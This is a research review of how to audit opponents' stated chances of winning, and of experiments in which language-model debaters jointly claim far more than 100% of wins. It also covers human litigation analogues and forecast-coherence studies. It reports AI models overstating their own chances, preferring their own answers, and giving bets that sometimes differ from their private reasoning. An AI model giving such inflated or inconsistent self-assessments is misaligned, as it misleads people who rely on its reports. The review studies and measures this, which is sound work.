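An auditor can avoid trying every pair of sets by using an equivalent test from *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019), which amounts to filling in a table. Each cell holds a hypothetical win rate for A, given one pair of stated chances, and the pattern is feasible if some set of win rates would make both parties calibrated. When the number of possible reports is finite, finding those win rates is a linear program. Checking only ranges of numbers, such as "70% or more", is not enough,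 because Arieli and colleagues construct an infeasible pattern that passes every check of that kind.

A simpler check uses the covariance of the two probabilities, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. Arieli and colleagues show that if an event has even odds under the common prior, the covariance between two forecasters' probabilities for it is at least −1/32. The sign flips when each opponent gives the probability of their own victory, so that covariance is at most +1/32. This limits how much two evenly matched opponents can both become more confident in the same contests.

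One pattern reaches the limit exactly. A says 75% in half of the contests and 25% in the other half. B says 50% in three quarters of each half. In the remaining quarter of each half, B knows the result and says 100% where A says 75% and 0% where A says 25%.

If two debaters both said 75% on half of the motions and both said 25% on the rest, their totals would average 100%, but the covariance would be 1/16, twice the limit of 1/32. The covariance check misses some infeasible patterns, though, including the example with 100 debates, where the covariance is only 0.0125. Correlation is even less useful, since Burdzy and Pitman note that it can take any value above −1 for two forecasters of the same event, which means any value below +1 for opponents.

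### How often can both sides be confident?

The tests above use the whole pattern of stated chances. There are also limits on how often a single large gap can occur. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, consider two forecasters who share a prior but have different information. For any d below 1/2, they prove that the forecasters' probabilities for an event differ by at least 1 − d in at most

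2d / (1 + d)

of cases, and that no smaller limit is possible. For opponents, this is a limit on how often the sum gap can be that large in either direction. A gap of 80 points or more corresponds to d = 0.2, so it can occur in at most one third of contests. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, give an independent proof and extend the result to larger groups of forecasters.

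The limit disappears when the gap is 50 points. If A knows nothing and always says 50%, while B always knows the result and says 0% or 100%, the gap is 50 points in every contest. Burdzy and Pal's bound therefore does not limit how often two opponents can both say 75%, which is also a 50-point gap.

A different bound does, because it counts only contests in which both sides are confident of winning. The bound is not stated in Burdzy and Pal or in Burdzy and Pitman, but it follows from adapting a short proof by Jim Pitman that appears in both papers. A party is confident if it puts its own chance of winning at 1 − d or more. Let u and v be the shares of contests in which A and B are confident, and let q be the share in which both are.

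1. Whenever both are confident, one of them loses. So q is no larger than the share of contests in which A is confident and loses, plus the share in which B is confident and loses.
2. A calibrated party loses at most a fraction d of the contests in which it is confident. So q ≤ d(u + v).
3. Adding u and v counts the contests in which both are confident twice. The share in which at least one is confident is u + v − q, which can't exceed one, so u + v ≤ 1 + q.
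4. Combining these gives q ≤ d(1 + q), and therefore q ≤ d / (1 − d).

For a threshold of 75%, d is 0.25 and the limit is one third. The debates with fatal flaws reach it exactly:

| Kind of debate | A's stated chance | B's stated chance | Share of debates | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a flaw | 75% | 75% | 1/3 | Each side half the time |
| B has a flaw | 75% | 0% | 1/3 | A |
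| A has a flaw | 0% | 75% | 1/3 | B |

A says 75% in two thirds of the debates. Of these, it wins every debate in which B has a flaw and half of the rest, so its win rate is 75%, as it claimed. Both debaters are calibrated and both are confident in a third of all debates, so the limit on how often this can happen cannot be lower than one third.

Both sides can give themselves at least a 60% chance in at most two thirds of contests, at least 90% in at most one ninth, and at least 95% in at most one nineteenth. Similar debates with a different mix of the three kinds would reach each of these limits, as with the Burdzy–Pal bound.

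These limits apply to long-run shares, so small samples can exceed them by luck. If two debaters both say 75% in one third of debates in the long run, the number of times this happens among 100 independent debates has a standard deviation of about 5. A count of 40 might be due to chance, but 60 would be very hard to explain that way.

### Opponents with different priors

Two opponents with different priors can honestly exceed all of these limits. Each might believe that judges favour its style of argument and give itself a 90% chance of winning each debate. Their probabilities would add up to 180% every time, and neither would be lying or contradicting itself. But they can't both win 90% of the debates, so at least one of them is miscalibrated.

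This holds in general because the limits depend only on calibration. Burdzy and Pitman point out that their assumption of a common prior is equivalent to requiring that, for each number a forecaster states, the event happens with that probability. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, set out the equivalence for two predictors whose reports are known but whose outcomes are not. Three statements are either all true or all false:

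- Some set of outcomes would make both predictors calibrated.
- Some common prior could have produced their reports.
- No bettor can secure an average profit by trading with both of them at their own prices.

In their example, two predictors estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. One gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The other always gives 50%. A bettor who trades with both can secure an average profit of just under 10 cents per case, whatever happens to the investments. If the second predictor were an opponent who gave 50% as the chance of *not* doubling, the two probabilities would add up to 90% on average.

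The reports alone don't show which predictor is wrong. But if there is outside evidence that one of them is calibrated, Kong and colleagues' method can use that predictor to correct the other. It makes the smallest change to the other's probabilities that would allow both to be calibrated. If the trusted predictor really is calibrated, this correction always improves the other's expected score when the two conflict.

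They tested the method on three families of small open language models. In each, the trusted predictor was the base model, and the suspect was the version later trained to follow instructions, which was usually more accurate but overconfident. The two models answered the same multiple-choice questions and were not opponents. On a general knowledge test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.7 to 3.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, with almost no change in accuracy. For LLaMA-3.1-8B it fell only from 25.3 to 13.4 points, which the researchers attribute to its base model's less informative probabilities. When they replaced the base model with a dummy that gave every answer the same probability, the improvement was much smaller. To correct one debater this way, an auditor would need good evidence that the other was well calibrated, and couldn't get it from the sum of their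 probabilities.

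## What happens when opponents state their own chances of winning?

Testing these rules on AI systems requires both sides' probabilities of winning the same contest, and few experiments have collected them. In the main one, Prasad and Nguyen had language models debate policy motions and state their chances of winning after every speech. In 60 debates between different models, the final probabilities added up to about 100 expected wins, although only 60 wins were possible.

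### The debates

The ten models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all date from 2024 or early 2025. They debated six motions, and each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. In each round the two models wrote at the same time, so each could read the speeches from earlier rounds but not its opponent's current one. After each speech, each model gave its chance of winning as a "bet" from 0 to 100. A panel of AI judges decided who won.

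Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one condition, different models debated each other and kept their bets private. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. The copies either bet privately, bet where the opponent could see, or bet after being told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Condition | Mean confidence after opening | Mean confidence after closing | Average total after closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
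|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 167% | 61.7% |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | 150% | 35.0% |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 148% | 33.3% |
| Copies told 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 114% | 0% |

The paper uses the figure 61.7% for two results, but it is correct for only one. In 37 of the 60 debates between different models, or 61.7%, both sides put their chances of winning above 75%. The paper also gives 61.7% as the share of all 240 debates in which both sides put their chances above 50%, but the correct share is 87.5%, or 210 debates. 61.7% is the sum of the debates in which both sides were between 51% and 75% (29.2%) and those in which both were above 75% (32.5%). It leaves out the 25.8% of debates in which one side was in the lower range and the other in the higher.

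The rise in confidence during the debates is a separate sign of error. If a debater's probabilities are coherent, they can't be predictably headed upward. If the next two rounds were sure to leave a debater at 83%, its probability should already be 83%. Each debater's probability will rise or fall as it reads its opponent's arguments, but over many debates these changes should roughly cancel, because an argument that helps one side hurts the other. In debates between different models, the two sides' probabilities instead went from an average total of 146% to 167%.

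It also moved in the wrong direction. Before the opening speeches, neither side knew what the other would argue. By the closing bets, both had read the same four earlier speeches, and each side's only private information was its own closing speech. Two honest debaters with a common prior should be closer to agreement at that point than at the start.

Public bets barely lowered the average total for copies, which was 148%, compared with 150% for private bets. They should have helped more, because honest opponents who learn from each other's numbers should move towards agreement. The prompts may also have differed in another way, because the public-bet prompt in the paper's appendix includes the sentence about a 50% chance. Models in that condition started at 63.5% on average, so either the sentence wasn't in the prompt they received or it had little effect.

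Prasad and Nguyen got better results from a further variant, which told models to think about why their opponent might win as well as why they might win themselves. Average confidence then rose only from about 67% to 70%. The prompt limited the rise, but two opponents at 70% still have probabilities that add up to 140% instead of 100%.

### Comparing the results with the limits

If opponents are calibrated, their stated chances of winning must add up to 100% on average. In the 60 debates between different models, the average total was about 167%, so the two sides' average overestimates add up to about 67 points. At least one side therefore overestimated its chances by an average of 33 points or more, whichever debaters the judges preferred.

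Luck could push the average above 100% in a small sample, but for honest opponents with a common prior, the average's standard deviation over 60 independent debates is at most 6.5 points. The observed gap is ten times that standard deviation, and the copies' gaps of 50 and 48 points are more than seven times it. Only the 14-point gap, from the copies that had been told 50%, is close to what luck could explain.

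Under the other limit, both sides can claim 75% or more in at most one third of contests, or 20 of the 60 debates. When different models debated each other, both sides did so in at least 37. If the true rate were one third and the debates were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 3.7, so 37 is far more than chance would explain.

The copies' results on this test are different. Both sides put their own chance of winning above 75% in 21 debates with private bets and in 20 with public bets, which is about as many as the limit allows. An auditor looking only at this count would have no grounds to object.

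The average total shows that this would be a mistake. Honest debaters could reach the limit only if their debates exactly matched the earlier example with fatal flaws. Whenever just one side was confident, that side would have to say exactly 75% and its opponent 0%. Each side would then average 50%, but the copies averaged about 75%.

The average is the stronger test here because it uses every number the debaters give. The count treats 76% and 99% alike and ignores a debater at 74%. Two debaters who said 74% every time would always pass the count, though together they would claim 148 wins per 100 debates. The one-third limit must also be loose enough to allow for the most lopsided private information honest debaters could have, whereas the average should be the same whatever private information they have.

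### How much do the objections matter?

Each model bet before it had seen its opponent's latest speech. This private information could make a total of 150% reasonable in a particular debate, but it can't explain an average total of 167%.

Another objection is that 50% may be the wrong baseline for an individual debater. Prasad and Nguyen treat it as the rational starting point, but the side arguing against the motion won about 70% of the debates between different models. A debater on that side could reasonably claim 70%, and one on the other side should have claimed 30%. A debater's true chance may also differ from 50% for other reasons. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI judges favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, and that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. So "72.9% against a rational 50%" is a poor description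 of any one debater's error. The two sides' chances should still add up to 100%, so this objection doesn't affect the test of their combined total. If both sides ended at about 83%, the side that usually won was about 13 points too high and the side that usually lost was about 53 points too high.

The AI judges also disagreed with each other, so their verdicts may not reliably show who argued better. But the sum test requires only that the panel name one winner. The disagreement makes the debaters' confidence harder to defend, because an unpredictable verdict should pull both estimates towards 50%. If the panel decided by tossing a coin, each side should say 50% however well it argued.

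Prasad and Nguyen paired some of the models according to earlier results, which could have had a small effect on the total. A strong model that expected an average opponent might honestly overestimate its chances against a strong one. But weak models should have underestimated theirs for the same reason, so the two effects should roughly cancel out. In the debates between copies of the same model, where this problem doesn't arise, the total was still about 150%.

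A more serious difficulty is that the debates were not independent, because all 60 used the same six motions and the same ten models. The debaters still claimed about 100 wins when only 60 were available, but the overlap affects what we can infer about other debates. If the gaps in debates on the same motion were perfectly correlated, the experiment would contain only six independent observations, and the standard deviation of the average gap could be as high as 20 points. The gap of 67 points is still more than three times that, and the gap of 50 points between copies is about two and a half times.

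Under this assumption, chance could explain the count of mutually confident debates. If the true rate were one third, the rate across six independent observations would have a standard deviation of about 19 points, and the observed 61.7% is only 28 points above one third. This is another reason to rely on the average. Neither test can rule out an influence that misled every model in every debate, such as training text that exaggerates how persuasive language models are, but such an influence would explain the overconfidence rather than cast doubt on it.

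The models also may not have treated their bets as probabilities. In one appendix of the paper, models stake tokens, and their gains and losses are proportional to the stake. A bettor with a favourable bet should then stake as much as possible, so a debater that believes it has a 60% chance of winning might sensibly bet 100. Totals from that version are therefore weak evidence of what the debaters believed. The main experiment, however, asked for a number that stood for the chance of winning. Models that had been told their chance was 50% made opening bets that averaged exactly 50.0, which suggests that they read the scale as intended.

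It is less certain that the number matches the model's reasoning, because Prasad and Nguyen report that the private explanations sometimes implied a different level of confidence from the bet. Bluffing is unlikely to have caused the high totals, though, since the opponent couldn't see the bets in most conditions, and the bets hardly changed when it could.

When copies of the same model argued both sides of the same motions, their stated chances of winning totalled about 150%. This could reflect *role bias*, an error that favours whichever side a party is on, or a general habit of giving high numbers when asked about success. Prasad and Nguyen asked each debater only about its own chances, and asking for its *opponent's* chance as well would help to separate the two explanations. A debater with role bias would give its opponent a low number, while one with a habit of giving high numbers might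 give 75% again.

### Newer models and other contests

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models. Newer models are much better at forecasting world events, but that doesn't mean they are better at judging their own chances against an opponent.

In the closest later experiment, *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) gave the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 questions about cause and effect, with answers such as yes or no. One model answered, the other criticised the answer, and they debated until they agreed. Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%. When a model defended its original answer against criticism, its confidence didn't go down, and when it switched to its opponent's answer, its confidence in the new answer usually went up. In 577 cases, the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer that the debate then corrected.

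If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and each is at least 60% confident, their probabilities add up to 120% or more. This resembles the result from the policy debates, but it is much weaker evidence of error. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 chose their own answers, so they were on opposite sides only when they disagreed. If two models are each right on 80% of questions, always state 80% confidence, and make their mistakes independently, both are perfectly calibrated. They will still disagree on 32% of the questions, and their probabilities will total 160% each time they do. Prasad and Nguyen avoided this problem by assigning the sides in advance.

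*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) helps to explain why discussion might raise confidence without improving it, although the models it studied were not opponents but copies of the same model discussing hard questions. On one set of mathematics problems, a Ministral model averaged 98.1% confidence but got only 14.4% of the answers right. Discussion also made confidence less informative. When a Qwen model reconsidered its answers alone, it was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but after discussion the difference was only 1.4 points.

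*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among agents that discussed whether evidence supported claims. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only at 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were correct 62.9% of the time, while those given with at least 90% confidence were correct about 58% of the time. If debaters in a contest behave the same way, those who start with a high estimate of their chances would keep it whatever their opponents argued.

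Competition may add to the effect. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared ordinary discussions among language models with discussions where the prompt made them compete. The models showed little exaggerated self-praise in the ordinary discussions and more under the competitive prompt, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The study didn't collect probabilities, so it can't show whether models that boast in their speeches also overestimate their chances in private.

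However, some evidence suggests that the two probabilities could add up to nearly 100% when a strong model faces a weak one. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had models compare their own answers with those of other models and pick the better one. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer 73% of the time, although it was better 66% of the time. Weaker models often preferred another model's reasoning even when their own answer was correct. These opposite errors would partly cancel in a match between a strong model and a weak one. But the models in this study read both answers before judging and had no assigned side to defend, so the conditions were quite different from a debate.

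Games would suit a repeat of the experiment because the rules settle who wins and no judge is needed. Recent work on games has instead examined one player's beliefs about hidden information. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three small models on five zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At each decision, they asked the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden state and compared its answer with the probabilities that follow from equilibrium play. The average total variation distance between the two, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, was 0.250 to 0.288. The models' actions also had little to do with their stated beliefs. Agreement between actions and beliefs was at most 0.19 better than chance, and in some cases slightly worse. A model's stated chance of winning might be just as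 weakly related to how it plays.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) covers newer models in another game with hidden information and checks how often they are right when they capture a piece with high confidence. Its main sample is 80 games played by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 62 such captures. GPT-5 mini made 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 8, too few to tell whether stronger models are better calibrated.

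Negotiation and litigation studies have put AI models on opposing sides but have not measured each side's estimate of its own chances. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared AI buyers and sellers with ideal Bayesian bargainers on how often they reached a deal, how long it took and how much of the possible gain they realised. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) assigned models to play plaintiff, defendant and judge through a five-stage trial and scored the quality of the judgment. In either setting, a researcher could get the data an audit needs by adding one question to each side's prompt, asking it to estimate its chances before the result.

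### How people compare

Research on people is older and more extensive. The closest human equivalent of the debate experiment comes from *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits an offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, so exactly half of all final offers succeed. In 1983 the psychologists Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman asked people in a bargaining experiment how likely the arbitrator was to choose their offer, and the average answer was 68%. If both sides gave that answer, their probabilities would total 136%, which is less than the 167% for different models and close to the 140% for models that had considered why they might lose.

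College debaters appear to be overconfident by a similar amount. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) compared American university debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. Prasad and Nguyen cite a mean prediction of 65% from that study, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points. If the predictions came equally from both sides of the same rounds, the average total would be 130%. The large standard deviation shows that many human debaters expected to lose. The models' predictions varied much less, so they were less useful for telling easy debates from hard ones.

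Meer and Van Wesep tested a theory that overconfidence persists because it improves performance. If confidence makes a debater more persuasive, some excess confidence is worth having, and experience won't remove it. Experience should still make predictions more precise, so that they vary less around the same average error, and Meer and Van Wesep report results consistent with this. In an audit, opponents' probabilities can therefore keep adding up to more than 100% even when the opponents are skilled at telling good chances from bad ones.

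The best evidence that being assigned a side causes the error comes from experiments by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues in the 1990s. They gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, and randomly assigned one person to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the two tried to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

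Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, even though both had read the same file and were assigned their sides at random. Neither different information nor different priors could therefore explain a consistent gap between the two sides. In one experiment, the average difference was about $18,600 when people learned their role before reading the file, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the difference was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. This suggests that much of the bias arises while people read, because they give more weight to evidence for their own side. Pairs whose predictions differed more also failed to settle more often.

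These predictions were of an amount of money, not a chance of winning, so strictly they have no sum gap. But they show that a disagreement measured before the outcome can predict something that matters. An AI debater learns its side before it does anything else, which matches the condition where people were more biased. Nobody seems to have tried the reverse order on opposing AI debaters, but *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found a related effect in AI summaries of court decisions, where models told to write for a particular legal role selected material that suited that role.

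A simple model of litigation shows why the gap leads to failed negotiations. As *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) explains, the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed in 1984 that a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than the savings from settling. Suppose the plaintiff gives itself a chance p, the defendant gives itself a chance q, the winner's prize is J, and a trial would cost the two sides c and k. The plaintiff won't accept less than pJ − c. The defendant won't pay more than (1 − q)J + k. No settlement can satisfy both if

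p + q − 1 > (c + k) / J.

The sum gap is the amount by which the two sides' stated chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $10,000, a gap of more than 20 points prevents a settlement. When both sides claim a 70% chance, the gap is 40 points, and the plaintiff wants at least $60,000 while the defendant will pay at most $40,000. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2016), both sides commonly claim about 70% at the start of mediation.

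In the same model, disputes with small gaps settle, so an auditor who looked only at trials would find totals well above 100% even among calibrated litigants. Auditors have to collect the numbers before anyone settles, which rarely happens outside the laboratory. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* notes that researchers have had to infer the parties' chances from how often cases go to trial and how often plaintiffs win.

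Asking people to criticise their own case has had mixed results. In another experiment with the motorcyclist's lawsuit, Babcock and her colleagues told people about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. But in a study described in the Wisconsin Law Journal, practising attorneys estimated their chance of reaching a minimum goal in one of their own cases that was heading for trial. They were overconfident, and those who first had to think of counterarguments did no better, although the technique had worked on simulated cases. The debate models improved with a similar prompt, but they were also arguing simulated cases with nothing at stake.

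In laboratory experiments on final-offer arbitration, *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* found that joint optimism pushed the two sides' final positions further apart and made disputes more likely. But *Overconfidence in Negotiation Revisited* (1997) argues that it can sometimes help negotiators, depending on how ambitious their goals are. A party might therefore have a reason to keep an inflated estimate even after an auditor points it out.

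Opponents may also be too pessimistic. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, reviewed experiments in which people judged themselves against others. People tended to believe they were better than others on easy tasks and worse on difficult ones. Two opponents who both find a contest very hard might therefore each expect to lose, and their chances would total less than 100%. Prasad and Nguyen used policy motions on which any fluent model can produce a plausible speech, which may be the kind of task where both sides are most likely to rate themselves ahead.

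## Does coherence predict accuracy once outcomes arrive?

Forecasters who contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate. The evidence comes from checking each forecaster's probabilities against one another, so it doesn't directly show that opponents with a small sum gap forecast accurately.

### Ten checks on models from 2024

Paleka and colleagues ran the first large test on language models. They built forecasters from eight models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. From these they built groups of logically related questions, and they asked the forecasters each question separately. For each of ten rules of probability, they correlated the forecasters' average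 incoherence with their Brier scores.

A positive correlation in the table means that more incoherent forecasters were less accurate. Each cell gives the result for the logarithmic metric, then for the frequentist metric.

| What the rule requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Two-step conditional: the same with a third event | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
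| And: "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| Negation: A and not-A total 100% | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Paraphrase: rewording A changes nothing | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Consequence: if A implies B, B is at least as likely | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| But: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| Expected evidence: P(A) is the weighted average of its values with and without B | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
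| And-or: P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| Or: "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

How closely forecasters followed the conditional rule was a good predictor of their accuracy on both sets of questions. How closely they followed the negation rule was a good predictor only on the platform questions. On the news questions, forecasters that broke the negation rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The news result can't be explained by every model passing the negation checks, because o1-mini failed more than half of them on both sets.

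One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass some of the checks by hedging. Always answering 50% satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation. It breaks only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules (half of a half is a quarter, not a half). On the news questions, those three rules had the highest correlations under the logarithmic metric. A check is probably a better indicator of accuracy if a forecaster can't pass it by staying near 50%.

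Chance is another possible reason. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing, because including them would have exaggerated the correlation. That left 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions, several of them versions of the same model. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 with 14 forecasters or 0.58 with 12. The negation rule's correlation of 0.60 is barely above the threshold, and its correlation of −0.36 is compatible with no relationship.

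### Newer models and stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger correlation among 15 newer models. They picked 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, and asked about each event in a new session.

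The models' rankings by average arbitrage profit and by Brier score agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Arbitrage profit separated the models much more clearly. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in arbitrage profit and only 32 in Brier score.

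Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because incoherent forecasts are guaranteed to lose some accuracy and both scores came from the same 14 events. If a model's arbitrage profit averages 0.199, moving its answers to the nearest coherent set must lower its Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, whatever the stocks do. If the probabilities in each of the seven pairs of complementary events totalled 140%, the reduction would be 0.04, which is twice the range of Brier scores in the study.

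The choice of task probably also strengthened the link between coherence and accuracy. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so a good forecast stays close to how often each range occurred in the past, and a model loses accuracy mainly by departing from those frequencies without good reason. Coherence may predict accuracy less well on questions where accuracy depends on finding the right news.

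Several of the models had training data from after the trading days. This leakage could also have inflated the correlation, because a model that had memorized a return would be both accurate and coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was released before the first of those days, so it couldn't have memorized the returns, and the narrow range of Brier scores suggests that memorization didn't help the other models much.

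Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the next-day figure. Incoherence was no worse at ten years than at two. No one can test whether it predicts accuracy this far ahead until those days arrive.

### How the wording changes the result

A model's coherence depends heavily on the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B and found that its next-day forecasts became more coherent when the prompt included how often past returns had fallen in each range. The forecasts became much less coherent when the researchers told the model to count those frequencies itself and adjust them. Naming the company made the forecasts slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less coherent.

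Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar inserted seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of them raised incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a comment about feeling optimistic and an admission of ignorance followed by a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even a mention of having had coffee that morning made a significant difference.

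Asking related questions together reduced incoherence the most. Incoherence fell when each query contained an event and its complement, and almost disappeared when each query contained all 14 events, but it rose when each query contained two loosely related events. The model could evidently apply the rules of probability when it saw the questions together.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested three models on complementary events, nested events and reworded questions about world affairs, with ten scenarios of each kind. When each question had its own chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a higher chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbas than of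 controlling at least 70%. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed one scenario in 30.

Those failure rates count any deviation as a failure, so a one-point gap counts as much as a 23-point one. Some of the reworded questions also had slightly different meanings. One pair asked whether courts would "block" a postal voting rule and whether they would "strike down" the rule, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The study didn't compare coherence with accuracy.

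Web search gives an AI agent another source of gaps, because separate runs may find different pages. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about 1,587 events and their complements. The typical gap (root mean square) was about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs for each question cut the mean squared gap by 76%, so most of it came from variation between runs. Averaging did little for GPT-OSS-120B, which had no search tool, because its answers rarely varied.

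These results limit what we can infer about a model from its coherence score. Two models' scores are comparable only if the prompts match, and Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that their ranking of models would stay the same with different prompts. Their prompt experiments measured only coherence, so we don't know whether a remark about coffee made the forecasts less accurate.

### When another model judges consistency

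FutureSearch measures something broader than obedience to the laws of probability. It sells AI forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in showing that forecasters can be ranked before any question resolves. Because it finds that the strongest agents rarely fail simple logical checks, it looks for implausible combinations of forecasts instead. (The large gaps that Yuan and colleagues found with GPT-5.1 suggest that this finding holds only for the newest agents, if at all.)

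Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These probabilities are coherent, because 7% is less than 8%, but they imply about an 88% chance that Russia will invade Austria if it invades another European country at all. A sensible correction would raise the first probability a little and lower the second a lot.

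FutureSearch has a language model check each agent's forecasts for inconsistencies and revise the forecasts to fix them. An agent's inconsistency score is the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer moves each forecast. The reviewer works through the questions in date order, so later questions can't influence earlier revisions.

Across 1,430 questions, nine agents' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, with 0.96 points of inconsistency per question, and also the most accurate. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 ranked last on both measures, with 2.04 points of inconsistency per question. Consistency distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

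The revised forecasts were also more accurate. Brier scores improved for all nine agents, significantly so for four of them:

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5 with a different agent framework | 0.0017 |
| The other five agents | 0.0003 to 0.0014 |

These gains are small, but 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard. Agents whose forecasts needed more revision gained more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The average gain was 0.0048 among only the forecasts that the reviewer changed.

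The main difficulty is that the reviewer has its own opinions about the world. Knowing that 7% is too high for Austria takes knowledge of geography and politics as well as the laws of probability. A good reviewer may change an agent's forecasts just because they differ from its own, and the "inconsistency" score would then partly measure distance from a competent second forecaster. That distance would also predict accuracy and explain why the revisions helped. FutureSearch could test this by showing the reviewer each forecast alone, without any related forecasts. If the revisions helped as much as before, consistency would have little to do with the gains.

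Repairs based only on logic have a weaker record of improving accuracy. Yuan and colleagues moved the GPT-5.1 forecasts to the nearest coherent set, which improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts, it removed every contradiction, but the score worsened by 4.0%.

Their figures also show that making forecasts coherent may not improve the original ones. The forecaster scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the same questions in negated form, although each pair concerned the same outcome. The nearest coherent pair lies midway between the two answers. Based on the average gap, moving to that midpoint would give a score of about 0.152 on both versions. Removing the contradiction always improves the combined score, but here the negated questions would improve a lot and the originals would not improve at all.

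### Weighting people by their coherence

Researchers on human judgment used this correlation before language models could forecast. If coherent people are more accurate, a group forecast should give them more weight. For example, suppose one person gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, while another gives 60% to each outcome. The nearest coherent pair to the second person's answers is 50% and 50%. A simple average of the two forecasts then gives the candidate a 65% chance of winning. If the coherent person counts three times as much, the group forecast is 72.5%.

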